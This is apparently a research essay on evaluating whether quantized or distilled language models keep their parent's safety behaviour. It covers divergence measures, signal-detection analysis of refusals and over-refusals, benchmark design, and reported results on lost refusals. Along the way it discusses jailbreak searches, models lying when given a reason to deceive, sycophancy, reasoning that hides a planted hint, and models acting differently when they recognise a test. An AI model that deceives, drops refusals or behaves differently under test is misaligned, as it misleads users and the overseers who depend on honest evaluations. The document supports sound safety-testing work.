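A large enough lead protects a model's top choice. Suppose the parent prefers token A, which is ahead of the runner-up by *g*. If the copy prefers some other token B, A must have lost its lead over B, which was at least *g*. A's loss of probability and B's gain must together cover that lead:

(*p*(A) − *q*(A)) + (*q*(B) − *p*(B)) ≥ *g*

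Total variation (TV) is the sum of all the losses in probability across the vocabulary, and also the sum of all the gains. Neither A's loss nor B's gain can exceed it, so the left side is at most 2TV. The top choice therefore cannot change unless TV is at least *g*/2. In the example above, "can't" led "can" by 0.5, so a TV below 0.25 could not have changed the top choice.

This protects only a model that always writes its most probable token. Many chat services sample from the probabilities instead, so there is no threshold below which a shift has no effect. The shift of 0.1 in the example would raise the share of answers that begin "I can" from 20% to 30%.

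Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proved the same bound and checked it at 2.76 million positions where the top token had changed. The study covers 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. It counts any change in the most probable next token as a flip, whether or not the change matters to the answer. The bound is loose, but the measured flip rate was about 1.05 times the average total variation, with a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means about 2% of the top choices have changed.

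KL divergence has no such fixed conversion. Doubling a small shift roughly doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate the average, to a degree that depends on the text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. For copies of the same model on the same text, it had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs. Published KL figures are therefore reasonable for ranking copies within one table but unreliable for comparing copies across tables.

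### Distance without direction

Neither KL divergence nor flip rate shows whether compression made a model better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of compressing a Gemma model by deleting weights that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on grade-school mathematics. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, studied this systematically with 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another. They split the change in a score into two factors. If *f* is the share of flips that are gains,

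copy's score = parent's score + churn × (2*f* − 1)

Across all the copies, those with higher KL divergence tended to have lower average benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). But the badly damaged copies produced most of that pattern. Among the 17 and 16 copies closest to their parents, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. In these copies, KL divergence still correlated with churn (0.94 and 0.55) but not with *f*.

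Correlations usually weaken when the range narrows, and these groups are small. Nikolić and colleagues also placed the boundary of each group where the correlation stopped being significant, which is circular. They addressed this by instead grouping the copies that kept at least 99% of the parent's score, and the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. The result is good evidence against using KL divergence to choose between two nearly intact copies, but not against using it to reject a badly damaged one, which is the use they recommend.

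### The best case for distance measures

The case for distance measures is that a copy whose outputs are nearly identical to the parent's on every prompt must also be nearly identical in safety. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that sorting outputs into groups can never increase the total variation between the two models' output distributions. A judge that labels responses as refusals or answers sorts them in this way. So if the distributions of complete responses to a prompt differ by a total variation of 0.02, the chance of a refusal can differ by at most 0.02. The same limit applies to any other label, including labels that no one has tested.

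Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, turn closeness of this kind into a target. They distinguish two standards:

- A task-lossless copy keeps its benchmark scores within the variation that random sampling produces anyway. Their method achieved this at 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight.
- A distribution-lossless copy has nearly the same next-token probabilities as its parent. They measure this by the expected acceptance rate, which is 1 − TV averaged over positions, and aim for about 0.99. This took 5.0 to 6.6 bits.

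The second standard is much stricter. A published 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model kept 99.9% of the original's average benchmark score, but its acceptance rate was only 0.954. Helcig and colleagues also fed answers written by an eight-billion-weight model to its distribution-lossless copy. The two models had the same top choice for 98.1% of 6,531 tokens, and the differences were stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation. The study's benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, but not refusal.

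An acceptance rate of 0.99 does not meet the proof's conditions because it applies to single tokens, and small differences accumulate over a response. Even if total variation were at most 0.01 at every position, the guaranteed chance that both models produce identical text would be only 90% after ten tokens (0.99¹⁰) and 37% after a hundred. If the first ten tokens settled whether the model refuses, the refusal rate could still fall by almost ten percentage points under this guarantee, though the actual drop is probably much smaller because most changed tokens are harmless.

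The proof also works in only one direction, since a large distance need not mean harm. Qamar and colleagues found a total variation of 0.56 between one model and its 4-bit copy at the end of the prompts in a common-sense test, but only 4.84% of the answers flipped and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Much of the shift was evidently among tokens that did not affect the choice of answer.

### How an average hides lost refusals

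More seriously, the acceptance rate is an average over texts, while the proof requires the copy to be close to the original model on every prompt. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, losing every refusal adds at most 0.001 to the average over prompts. The copy's acceptance rate might fall from 0.995 to 0.994, which is still above the 0.99 target.

The real effect would usually be even smaller. By the margin argument, a total variation just above 0.25 at a single token could turn "can't" into "can". In a 100-token refusal, that adds 0.0025 to the average for the response and 0.0000025 to the average over 1,000 prompts of equal length. Ordinary variation between compression runs is far larger. *SHq* (2026), which tests a newer quantization method, found that repeating GPTQ on different hardware can shift the acceptance rate by 0.0002 at 4 to 6 bits and by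 0.0019 at 2 or 3 bits.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, give a real example. They left the weights alone and quantized the cache, where a model keeps intermediate values for the text it has read so far. Their measure counts flips in the harmful direction only:

share of refusals lost = (requests the parent refuses and the copy answers) / (requests the parent refuses)

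Changes in perplexity can be a poor guide to changes in refusal behavior. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, though its perplexity rose by just 3%. A 3-bit cache raised Llama-3.1's perplexity to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

Xu and colleagues did not measure total variation on the harmful requests, so their result is evidence against relying on perplexity on ordinary text, but not against every distance measure. Total variation on those requests cannot have been negligible at every token. The models always wrote their most probable token, so where a copy first departed from the parent's refusal, the total variation must have been at least half the gap between the parent's probabilities for its two most probable tokens.

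### Distance on safety prompts only

To keep ordinary prompts from diluting the result, a tester can measure distance where refusals occur. The tester collects harmful requests, has the parent model answer them, runs the copy over the same text, and averages the total variation distance between the two models' next-token predictions over the answers only.

Averaging the distance over the parent's whole answer can hide a lost refusal. Once the copy is given the parent's "I can't help with", it will probably continue the refusal much as the parent did, even if it would never have begun one. The difference shows up in the first few tokens, so the tester should report the distance on those separately.

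A distance on safety prompts also has no direction. This invented example splits the refusing openings in two and compares three copies with their parent:

| Next token after "I" | Parent | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can't" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cannot" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "can" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
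| Total variation from parent | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence from parent | – | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.277 |

Only copy B has become more likely to comply, yet it has the lowest KL divergence. Copy A refuses more often than the parent but has the same total variation distance as B. Copy C scores worst on both measures and is the only copy whose most likely word changes, but it has only swapped one refusing word for another. Adding up the probabilities of the refusing words before comparing the models would distinguish these cases, but the tester would then have defined a task and would no longer be measuring overall distance.

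Nikolić and colleagues tried a similar restriction for ordinary abilities, measuring KL divergence only on the answers to task-like prompts. The measure still failed to rank the copies closest to the parent. Refusals might be more predictable, since a copy can hardly improve on a parent that already refuses nearly everything, but their benchmarks did not include a refusal test.

The distance also doesn't measure how severe a failure is. A copy that starts to explain how to pick a lock may show the same total variation at the same token as one that starts to explain how to make a nerve agent. Nor does the distance measure what the copy would go on to write, because teacher forcing makes it predict each token from the parent's text rather than its own. The distance would be the same whether a copy that complies might produce a working recipe or a few vague sentences.

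*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a reasoning model with its 3-bit copy on mathematics problems, again using the same text for both. The KL divergence was highest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning may change course. An average over the thousands of tokens in a long chain of reasoning gives such a word no more weight than any other, even if it leads to a different conclusion.

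These distances may not be available for distilled students. KL divergence and total variation compare probabilities token by token, so both models must use the same tokenizer, and a student built separately from its teacher may use a different one. Felicio's conversion from total variation to flips is also untested for distillation. A student could phrase everything differently from its teacher and still refuse the same requests, and a tester can find this out only by labeling the student's answers to them.

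## Turning a safety behavior into a measurable task

Once a tester labels the answers, a change has a direction: the copy answers a request that the parent refused, or refuses one that the parent answered. To get a measurement from such labels, the tester needs the same four parts as a radiologist. This table sets Yu and colleagues' study of heart scans beside a test of refusal:

| Part | Heart scans | Refusal |
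|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the heart muscle has a defect | Decide whether to decline a request or answer it |
| Population | Simulated patients, half of them with a defect | A declared set of harmful and harmless requests |
| Observer | An algorithm that reads each scan | A judge that labels each response |
| Figure of merit | Area under the ROC curve | How well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests |

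The comparison is inexact because the algorithm in the heart study made the diagnosis, while a judge only records a decision the model has already made. The model is therefore more like the reader of the scan than the scan itself, and the judge's mistakes add to the model's own.

A result means little unless the tester states all four parts. For example, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAS* that the attack success rate depends on the prompts, the judge and the settings used to generate answers. Naming the benchmark is a poor substitute for stating these parts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently.

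The judge must be able to detect the behavior being measured. A classifier that looks for harmful content will label a needless refusal "safe", so it cannot count over-refusals (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026). The tester must also decide in advance how to label responses that neither refuse nor comply. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted responses from 13 models into six kinds, and about a third were clarifying questions. Their refusal analysis counts both a clarifying question and a full set of harmful instructions as non-refusals. A yes-or-no count also fails to distinguish hedged help from full compliance. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest biology requests.

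### Refusal as signal detection

If a quantized or distilled copy refuses fewer harmful requests, it may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or it may refuse fewer requests of every kind. The refusal rate on harmful requests alone isn't enough to tell which. Among the models in *SSP-Bench* (2026), those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836).

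Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two explanations. Suppose the model gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and declines if the score exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. In the simplest version, the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If *H* is the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the refusal rate on harmless ones, then

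*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.64 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. The criterion *c* is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means the model leans toward answering.

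The table shows a hypothetical parent model and two compressed copies. The last column gives the share of harmless requests each model would refuse if we set its threshold so that it refused 95% of harmful ones.

| Model | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | *F* when *H* is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 | 5% |
| Copy A | 85% | 1% | 3.36 | 0.65 | 4% |
| Copy B | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 | 15% |

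Both copies answer 15% of the harmful requests, three times the parent's share. Copy A still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as the parent does, and only its threshold for refusing has changed. Copy B has become worse at distinguishing them, so to match the parent on harmful requests, it would have to refuse three times as many harmless ones.

Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and the rates above apply. The parent answers 5 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 4,995 harmless ones. Copy A answers 15 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 999 harmless ones, while copy B answers 15 and wrongly refuses 4,995. Most users would prefer copy A to the parent, but it answers three times as many harmful requests. Its high *d′* suggests that a simple repair could work, but doesn't make it safe to release without one.

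Both patterns occur in real models. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to written requests and measured how refusals changed. With the image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%, and 4.8% of harmless ones, down from 20.9%. Its *d′* was 1.11 before and 1.12 after, so almost the whole change was in the criterion. Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%, but its refusals of harmless ones barely changed, so its *d′* fell from 1.75 to about 1.0.

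The two problems need different fixes. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation, mostly changes the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that *c* averaged 0.55 under prompts that told models to answer directly and 0.30 under prompts that told them to refuse unsafe requests. The shift was in the same direction for all 13 models, whereas the effects on *d′* were smaller and varied between models. A stricter system prompt might therefore fix copy A but is unlikely to fix copy B.

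Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They tested whether models can tell when a tool is worth using. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations moved its criterion. Training the model to imitate this altered version made the shift permanent, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. If refusal works the same way, copy B needs further training on labeled requests or less aggressive compression.

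Other measures mix the two effects. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on requests a model should refuse minus the rate on those it should answer. J is a better guide than the refusal rate alone. In their comparison, Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked seventh by refusal rate. But J also changes when only the threshold moves, from 0.90 for the parent above to 0.84 for copy A.

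*d′* becomes unstable when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, and infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total, a correction they take from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999). Even with this correction, going from one refusal to four on 200 harmless requests changes *d′* by 0.43, more than two-thirds of the gap between copy B and the parent. The corrected *z*(*F*) also depends on the number of requests. A model that refuses none of 200 harmless requests gets −2.81, and one that refuses none of 1,000 gets −3.29. Testers should therefore run parent and copy on the same requests and publish *H* and *F* next to *d′* and *c*.

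### Getting a graded score

A tester cannot tell from one pair of rates whether the two groups of scores have the same spread. If they don't, moving the threshold can change *d′* even though the model separates the groups as well as before. A radiologist avoids this problem by rating how suspicious each scan looks, which gives a whole ROC curve. A model usually gives one answer, so the tester has to get a graded score another way.

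One option is to send each request several times and treat the share of refusals as a rating. With ten responses per request, the share runs from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. The tester can then calculate an AUC from these shares, counting each tie as half. Many requests will tie, because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests all ten times.

Repeated sampling also shows how unreliable single answers are. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times, across four temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Each response was labeled "refuse", "partial" or "comply", and 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends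 one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Raising the temperature to move a model's threshold can also change its sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three models judge factual claims and found that a higher temperature changed both. The parent and the copy should therefore run at the same temperature, preferably the one users get.

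Another option is to read the score from the model's probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) lists stock refusal openings and adds up the probability of each:

*P*(refuse) = Σ *P*(opening | request)

The probability of an opening is the product of its token probabilities. If a model begins with "I" 90% of the time and follows it with "cannot" 70% of the time, "I cannot" contributes 0.63 to the score. This method takes little compute and gives a finer score than ten samples. But if the copy switches to a refusal phrase that isn't on the list, its score will fall even if it refuses as often as before. The score also doesn't detect when a response opens with an apology and then complies.

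Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B to begin every response with a marker for either refusing or responding, so the probability of the refusal marker serves as a graded score. By changing how high that probability had to be before the model used the marker, they could trade missed refusals against needless ones without retraining. This wouldn't work as a test of an existing model, which has no such marker, but it shows how moving only the threshold changes both kinds of error.

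Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) used those data in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* to check a close relative of *d′*:

*K* = ln(*H*/(1 − *H*)) + ln((1 − *F*)/*F*)

For one of the models, *K* averaged 3.47 across the thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a single number described fairly well how able that model was to separate the two groups. The data also included refusals of questions that the model couldn't answer for other reasons, such as missing information, so the result supports using *d′* on harmful requests only indirectly.

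### Choosing the prompts

Easy prompts are of little use for comparing a parent model with its copy, because both will probably answer a request for a soup recipe and refuse a blunt request for bomb instructions. Rounding errors are more likely to change the response to a borderline request, so testers include many borderline requests.

Several public sets collect harmless requests that models tend to refuse. XSTest has 250 handwritten ones and pairs them with unsafe requests that use the same alarming words (*CourtGuard*, 2026). *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts for comparison. FalseReject's test set has 1,187 prompts in 46 categories. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses it as an independent check because people annotated it, whereas a language model rewrote the OR-Bench prompts.

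Refusal rates on such sets vary widely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on ten public sets and describes the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell those models apart. The open models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of OR-Bench's hard subset when given only text. The difficulty of the set also affects *d′*. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of a harmless set. Its *d′* is 3.70. If the same model refuses 20% of a harder harmless set, its *d′* falls to 2.49. A *d′* from an enriched set can therefore support a comparison between parent and copy on that set, but not a claim about how often either model fails in ordinary use.

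To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the tester has to weight each kind of request by how common it is. Suppose 2% of harmless requests resemble the hard subset, and the model refuses 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. The weights have to come from records of real use, which outside testers rarely have.

Enrichment can also bias the comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected prompts near the boundary between answering and refusing, and models refused these much more often than prompts from the original pool. Suppose a tester keeps only the prompts that the parent refused on a first try, including some that it refuses only half the time. Even an identical copy would refuse fewer of them, because the parent's first run counts every selected prompt as a refusal. The tester can avoid this by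 running the parent again on the selected prompts and comparing the copy with that second run.

Another risk is that harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harm. If the harmful ones are shorter or blunter, a model can separate them by style. Weidener and colleagues guard against this with 47 sets of three biology requests. The requests in each set ask for the same design work on different proteins: one from a human, one from a dangerous microbe and one from a select agent or toxin. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) instead grades its 300 requests on five levels of harm. With enough requests at each level, a tester could plot the refusal rate against harm. The steepness of the curve would correspond roughly to sensitivity, and the level of harm at which it passes 50% would correspond roughly to criterion.

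The population should also cover the languages and settings in which people use the copy. Detecting lost refusals in Turkish requires a Turkish test and a judge that can read Turkish. In conversations with several turns, the parent and copy may give different early answers, so the context before the harmful request may also differ. A tester can give both models the same written history, which isolates the last decision, or let each conversation run freely, which is closer to what users experience. Even a harmless history can affect whether a model complies. In Jordan's experiment, which asked for controversial opinions, all nine models were less likely to comply if they had first answered a neutral question.

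In agent tasks, where a model uses tools or delegates work, the judge should label the model's actions as well as its words, since a model could express concern about a harmful task and then carry it out. The software around the model can also affect its safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three agent setups. Two of the setups changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point, but the third, which split questions into subtasks, lowered it by 7.3 points. That setup often removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, so part of the drop may come from the altered question rather than from less safe behavior.

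### Tasks for honesty and readable reasoning

A false answer may be a lie or a mistake. To test for lies, the tester first asks the original model and its compressed copy each factual question several times under a neutral prompt, and keeps the questions that both reliably answer correctly. The tester then asks those questions again with a reason to deceive, such as an instruction to sell a product with a known defect. Each model's score is the share of these known facts that it now misstates. The tester should separately report the questions that only the original could answer, because the copy's errors on them reflect lost knowledge.

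Signal detection works well for measuring sycophancy if the user is sometimes right. The tester has a user object to some correct answers and some wrong ones, and counts how often the model changes its answer in each case. Suppose the parent gives way to 80% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones, and the copy to 90% and 34%. Both have a *d′* of about 1.7, so the copy distinguishes valid objections from invalid ones as well as the parent does, although it gives way more readily. A test with only invalid objections would have made the copy look worse at recognizing when it was right.

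A control task helps here as well. Gringras found that a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy tested factual recall instead, and kept it as a control. The format also needs to stay fixed, because models scored 19.6 points better on the real sycophancy questions with open answers than with multiple choice.

When the safety behavior is readable reasoning, the natural observer is the person or program that monitors it. The tester collects reasoning from tasks in which the model did something forbidden and from tasks in which it didn't. The monitor rates each text for signs of misconduct without seeing the outcome, and the AUC measures how well the ratings separate the two groups. This test is closer to radiology than the refusal test is, because the monitor reads the reasoning as a radiologist reads a scan.

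In the planted-hint test, the tester should report how often the hint changes the answer as well as how often the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a hint changes 80 of the parent's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 40 of them. The same hint changes 120 of the copy's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 48. The disclosure rate falls from 50% to 40%, and the number of answers changed by the hint without any mention of it rises from 40 to 72. The tester should also measure the false-alarm rate on prompts without a hint, because a model that always claimed to have used a hint would otherwise get a perfect score.

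### Where the comparison with radiology breaks down

In radiological theory, processing an image cannot add evidence for an ideal observer. This limit does not carry over to compression, which changes the model but not the prompt it receives. No theorem therefore prevents a compressed model from separating harmful and harmless requests better than its parent does.

A more practical difficulty is that people disagree about which requests are harmful, and no rule settles the question. For tool use, Dong and colleagues could calculate the right answer from the rule that a humidifier helps a dry room and harms a wet one. In Larsen's data, 89% of the copyright requests got unstable answers, compared with none of the self-harm requests, perhaps because it is less clear whether reproducing protected text is harmful.

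Testers can use an external standard to decide which requests are harmful. Weidener and colleagues assigned their biology requests to risk levels using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. This makes the labels reproducible, but not every request about a listed toxin is harmful, since the work might lead to an antidote. Testers can also use a developer's written policy as the standard. The test then measures whether the copy still follows the policy, regardless of whether the policy is good. Testers can report contested requests separately, or count flips between parent and copy. Counting flips doesn't require deciding which requests are harmful, although somebody still has to decide whether a flip matters.

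Users search for failures. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of success (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 15%, the chance is 96%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, failures cluster on certain requests, so picking a request at random and repeating it would usually work less often, while a skilled attacker who changes the wording could do better. The task should therefore include the search. The tester fixes an attack method and a number of attempts, runs the attack separately against the original model and its quantized or distilled copy, and measures how often it succeeds against each, though the result covers only the attacks in the test.

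A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and public prompts may have been in its training data. Comparing the copy with its parent removes the effect of recognition only if both recognize the test equally often, and compression could change that. Private, newly written prompts reduce the problem. A tester can also write each request in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark item and one that appears in an ordinary conversation. If the copy's behavior differs more between the two versions than the parent's does, the benchmark score is a poor guide to how the copy behaves in use.

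## What quantization does to refusal

Tests of refusal in quantized models give conflicting results, sometimes for the same model. Early studies did not settle the question. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) ran a broad set of trust tests on compressed Llama 2 models. It found that quantization was generally safer than deleting weights, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026). *Beyond Perplexity* (Zhichao Xu et al., 2024) argued that perplexity is a poor guide to a compressed model's safety. But it tested for toxic text, stereotypes and false answers rather than refusals, according to the survey of earlier work in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025).

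Later studies measured refusals directly. A 2026 study of small models reported the largest losses, but a bigger experiment published the same month found that 4-bit weights usually did no harm to refusal.

### Copies that write well and refuse less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a quantized copy that still writes well can skip a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models are Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, Microsoft's phi-2 with 2.8 billion, and Mistral-7B. The formats are GGUF from 16 bits down to 2, 4-bit AWQ (five copies), and 4-bit GPTQ (six copies). The baseline was the 16-bit version for the four smaller models and an 8-bit version for the two larger ones.

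Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. The main score was BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare a model's text with a reference text. To test refusal, Kadadekar gave each copy 100 blunt harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts.

Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 percentage points below the baseline, or better, while its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Nine copies met this rule, with refusal losses of about 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed it on quality. Three of the nine were:

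| Copy | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +0.98 | −13.64 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers. The other four were all made from Qwen models, and their refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 points. Their quality also fell too much for them to count as hidden dangers, so a quality check could have caught them.

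GGUF copies changed much less. When a language model judged the responses, no GGUF copy at 4 bits or more differed from its baseline by more than 2.73 points. The largest difference was 8.18 points at 3 bits and 16.36 at 2 bits.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, using 36 pairs of measures. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every pair would have mixed signs if quality and safety were unrelated. The chance of all six models having the same sign would then be only 2 in 64. The result counts against a strong relationship that holds in every model, but the individual copies are better evidence that a quality check can miss lost refusals.

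### Lost refusals or different wording

The refusal losses in Kadadekar's table match those in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an earlier account of the same data from Kadadekar's own research program. That report shows where they came from: a program that searches responses for about 15 stock refusal phrases. A copy that refuses in new words therefore counts as complying. The report also gives refusal rates from a language-model judge, and the losses are often smaller:

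| Copy | Loss by phrase search | Loss by language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | 12.3 | 3.7 |

Neither of the two GGUF copies that Kadadekar classed as hidden dangers had a drop in refusal rate close to 10 points by the judge's labels. The refusal rate of the 2-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 93.6% to 36.8% by phrase search, but only from 100% to 97.7% by the judge's labels. Some of that copy's output was garbled, which neither method handles well.

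Phrase search can also understate a loss. It detected refusals in only 23.6% of the baseline Mistral-7B's responses, while the judge found them in 91.3%, so phrase search could show a fall of at most 23.6 points. It put the loss for Mistral's AWQ copy at 16 points. Kadadekar's summary reports that the largest change the judge found in an AWQ copy was 56.8 points, more than any of the smaller models lost. That figure is almost certainly for Mistral, because Qwen2.5-7B's AWQ copy still used stock refusals in nearly 80% of its responses.

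Kadadekar had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 responses from the safety tests. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of the responses, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.873. Agreement was 91.1% on the blunt harmful requests and 86.1% on the jailbreaks. Many disagreements involved harmful answers wrapped in disclaimers, which the second judge labeled as complying more often than the first did.

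The agreement between the two judges makes it unlikely that the large losses come from one judge's errors, although two language models can make the same mistakes and nobody checked their judgments against people's. Kadadekar also reports that none of the ten cases changed category under the second judge, which is hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures for the GGUF copies. The judges' agreement does not validate the phrase search.

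### Little average harm in nine models

Prasad and Pal (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ, and with 4-bit AWQ. They ran almost every combination at six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 161 configurations. A panel of six language models judged about 322,000 responses, roughly 2,000 per configuration.

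Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest safety at 16 bits. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit weights can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

The fall in attack success rate in seven of the nine models is weak evidence that quantization makes models safer. If small changes were equally likely in either direction, seven or more of nine would fall about 9% of the time. A damaged copy may also score lower because it writes useless instructions. The result does show that 4-bit AWQ does not usually cause large safety losses. But one model's attack success rate nearly doubled, and the average over all nine does not make that model safer to release.

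Temperature mattered more than quantization in this experiment, mainly by making decisions less consistent. At temperature 1, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% among vulnerable models, while average attack success often changed only modestly. Unstable decisions help anyone who can resend a request. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

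Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, so their experiment cannot directly confirm or refute Kadadekar's results for 4-bit GPTQ. But their AWQ results conflict with Kadadekar's, since all five AWQ copies in that study lost refusals.

### Harder questions and human labels

Kharinaev and colleagues built a harder test, OpenSafetyMini, by filtering an existing set of risky questions. For each question, they asked GPT-4o ten times to estimate how likely a model would be to decline it, and they dropped questions with an average below 50%. They also removed poor questions by hand, leaving 1,067. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four quantization methods.

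AWQ is one of the four. QUIK leaves some important parts of the weights unquantized. QUIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which encodes several weights together instead of rounding each one separately. A language-model judge labeled the responses, with these shares judged safe:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
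| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QUIP# at 4 bits. So neither the method nor the number of bits is enough to predict how safe a quantized model will be.

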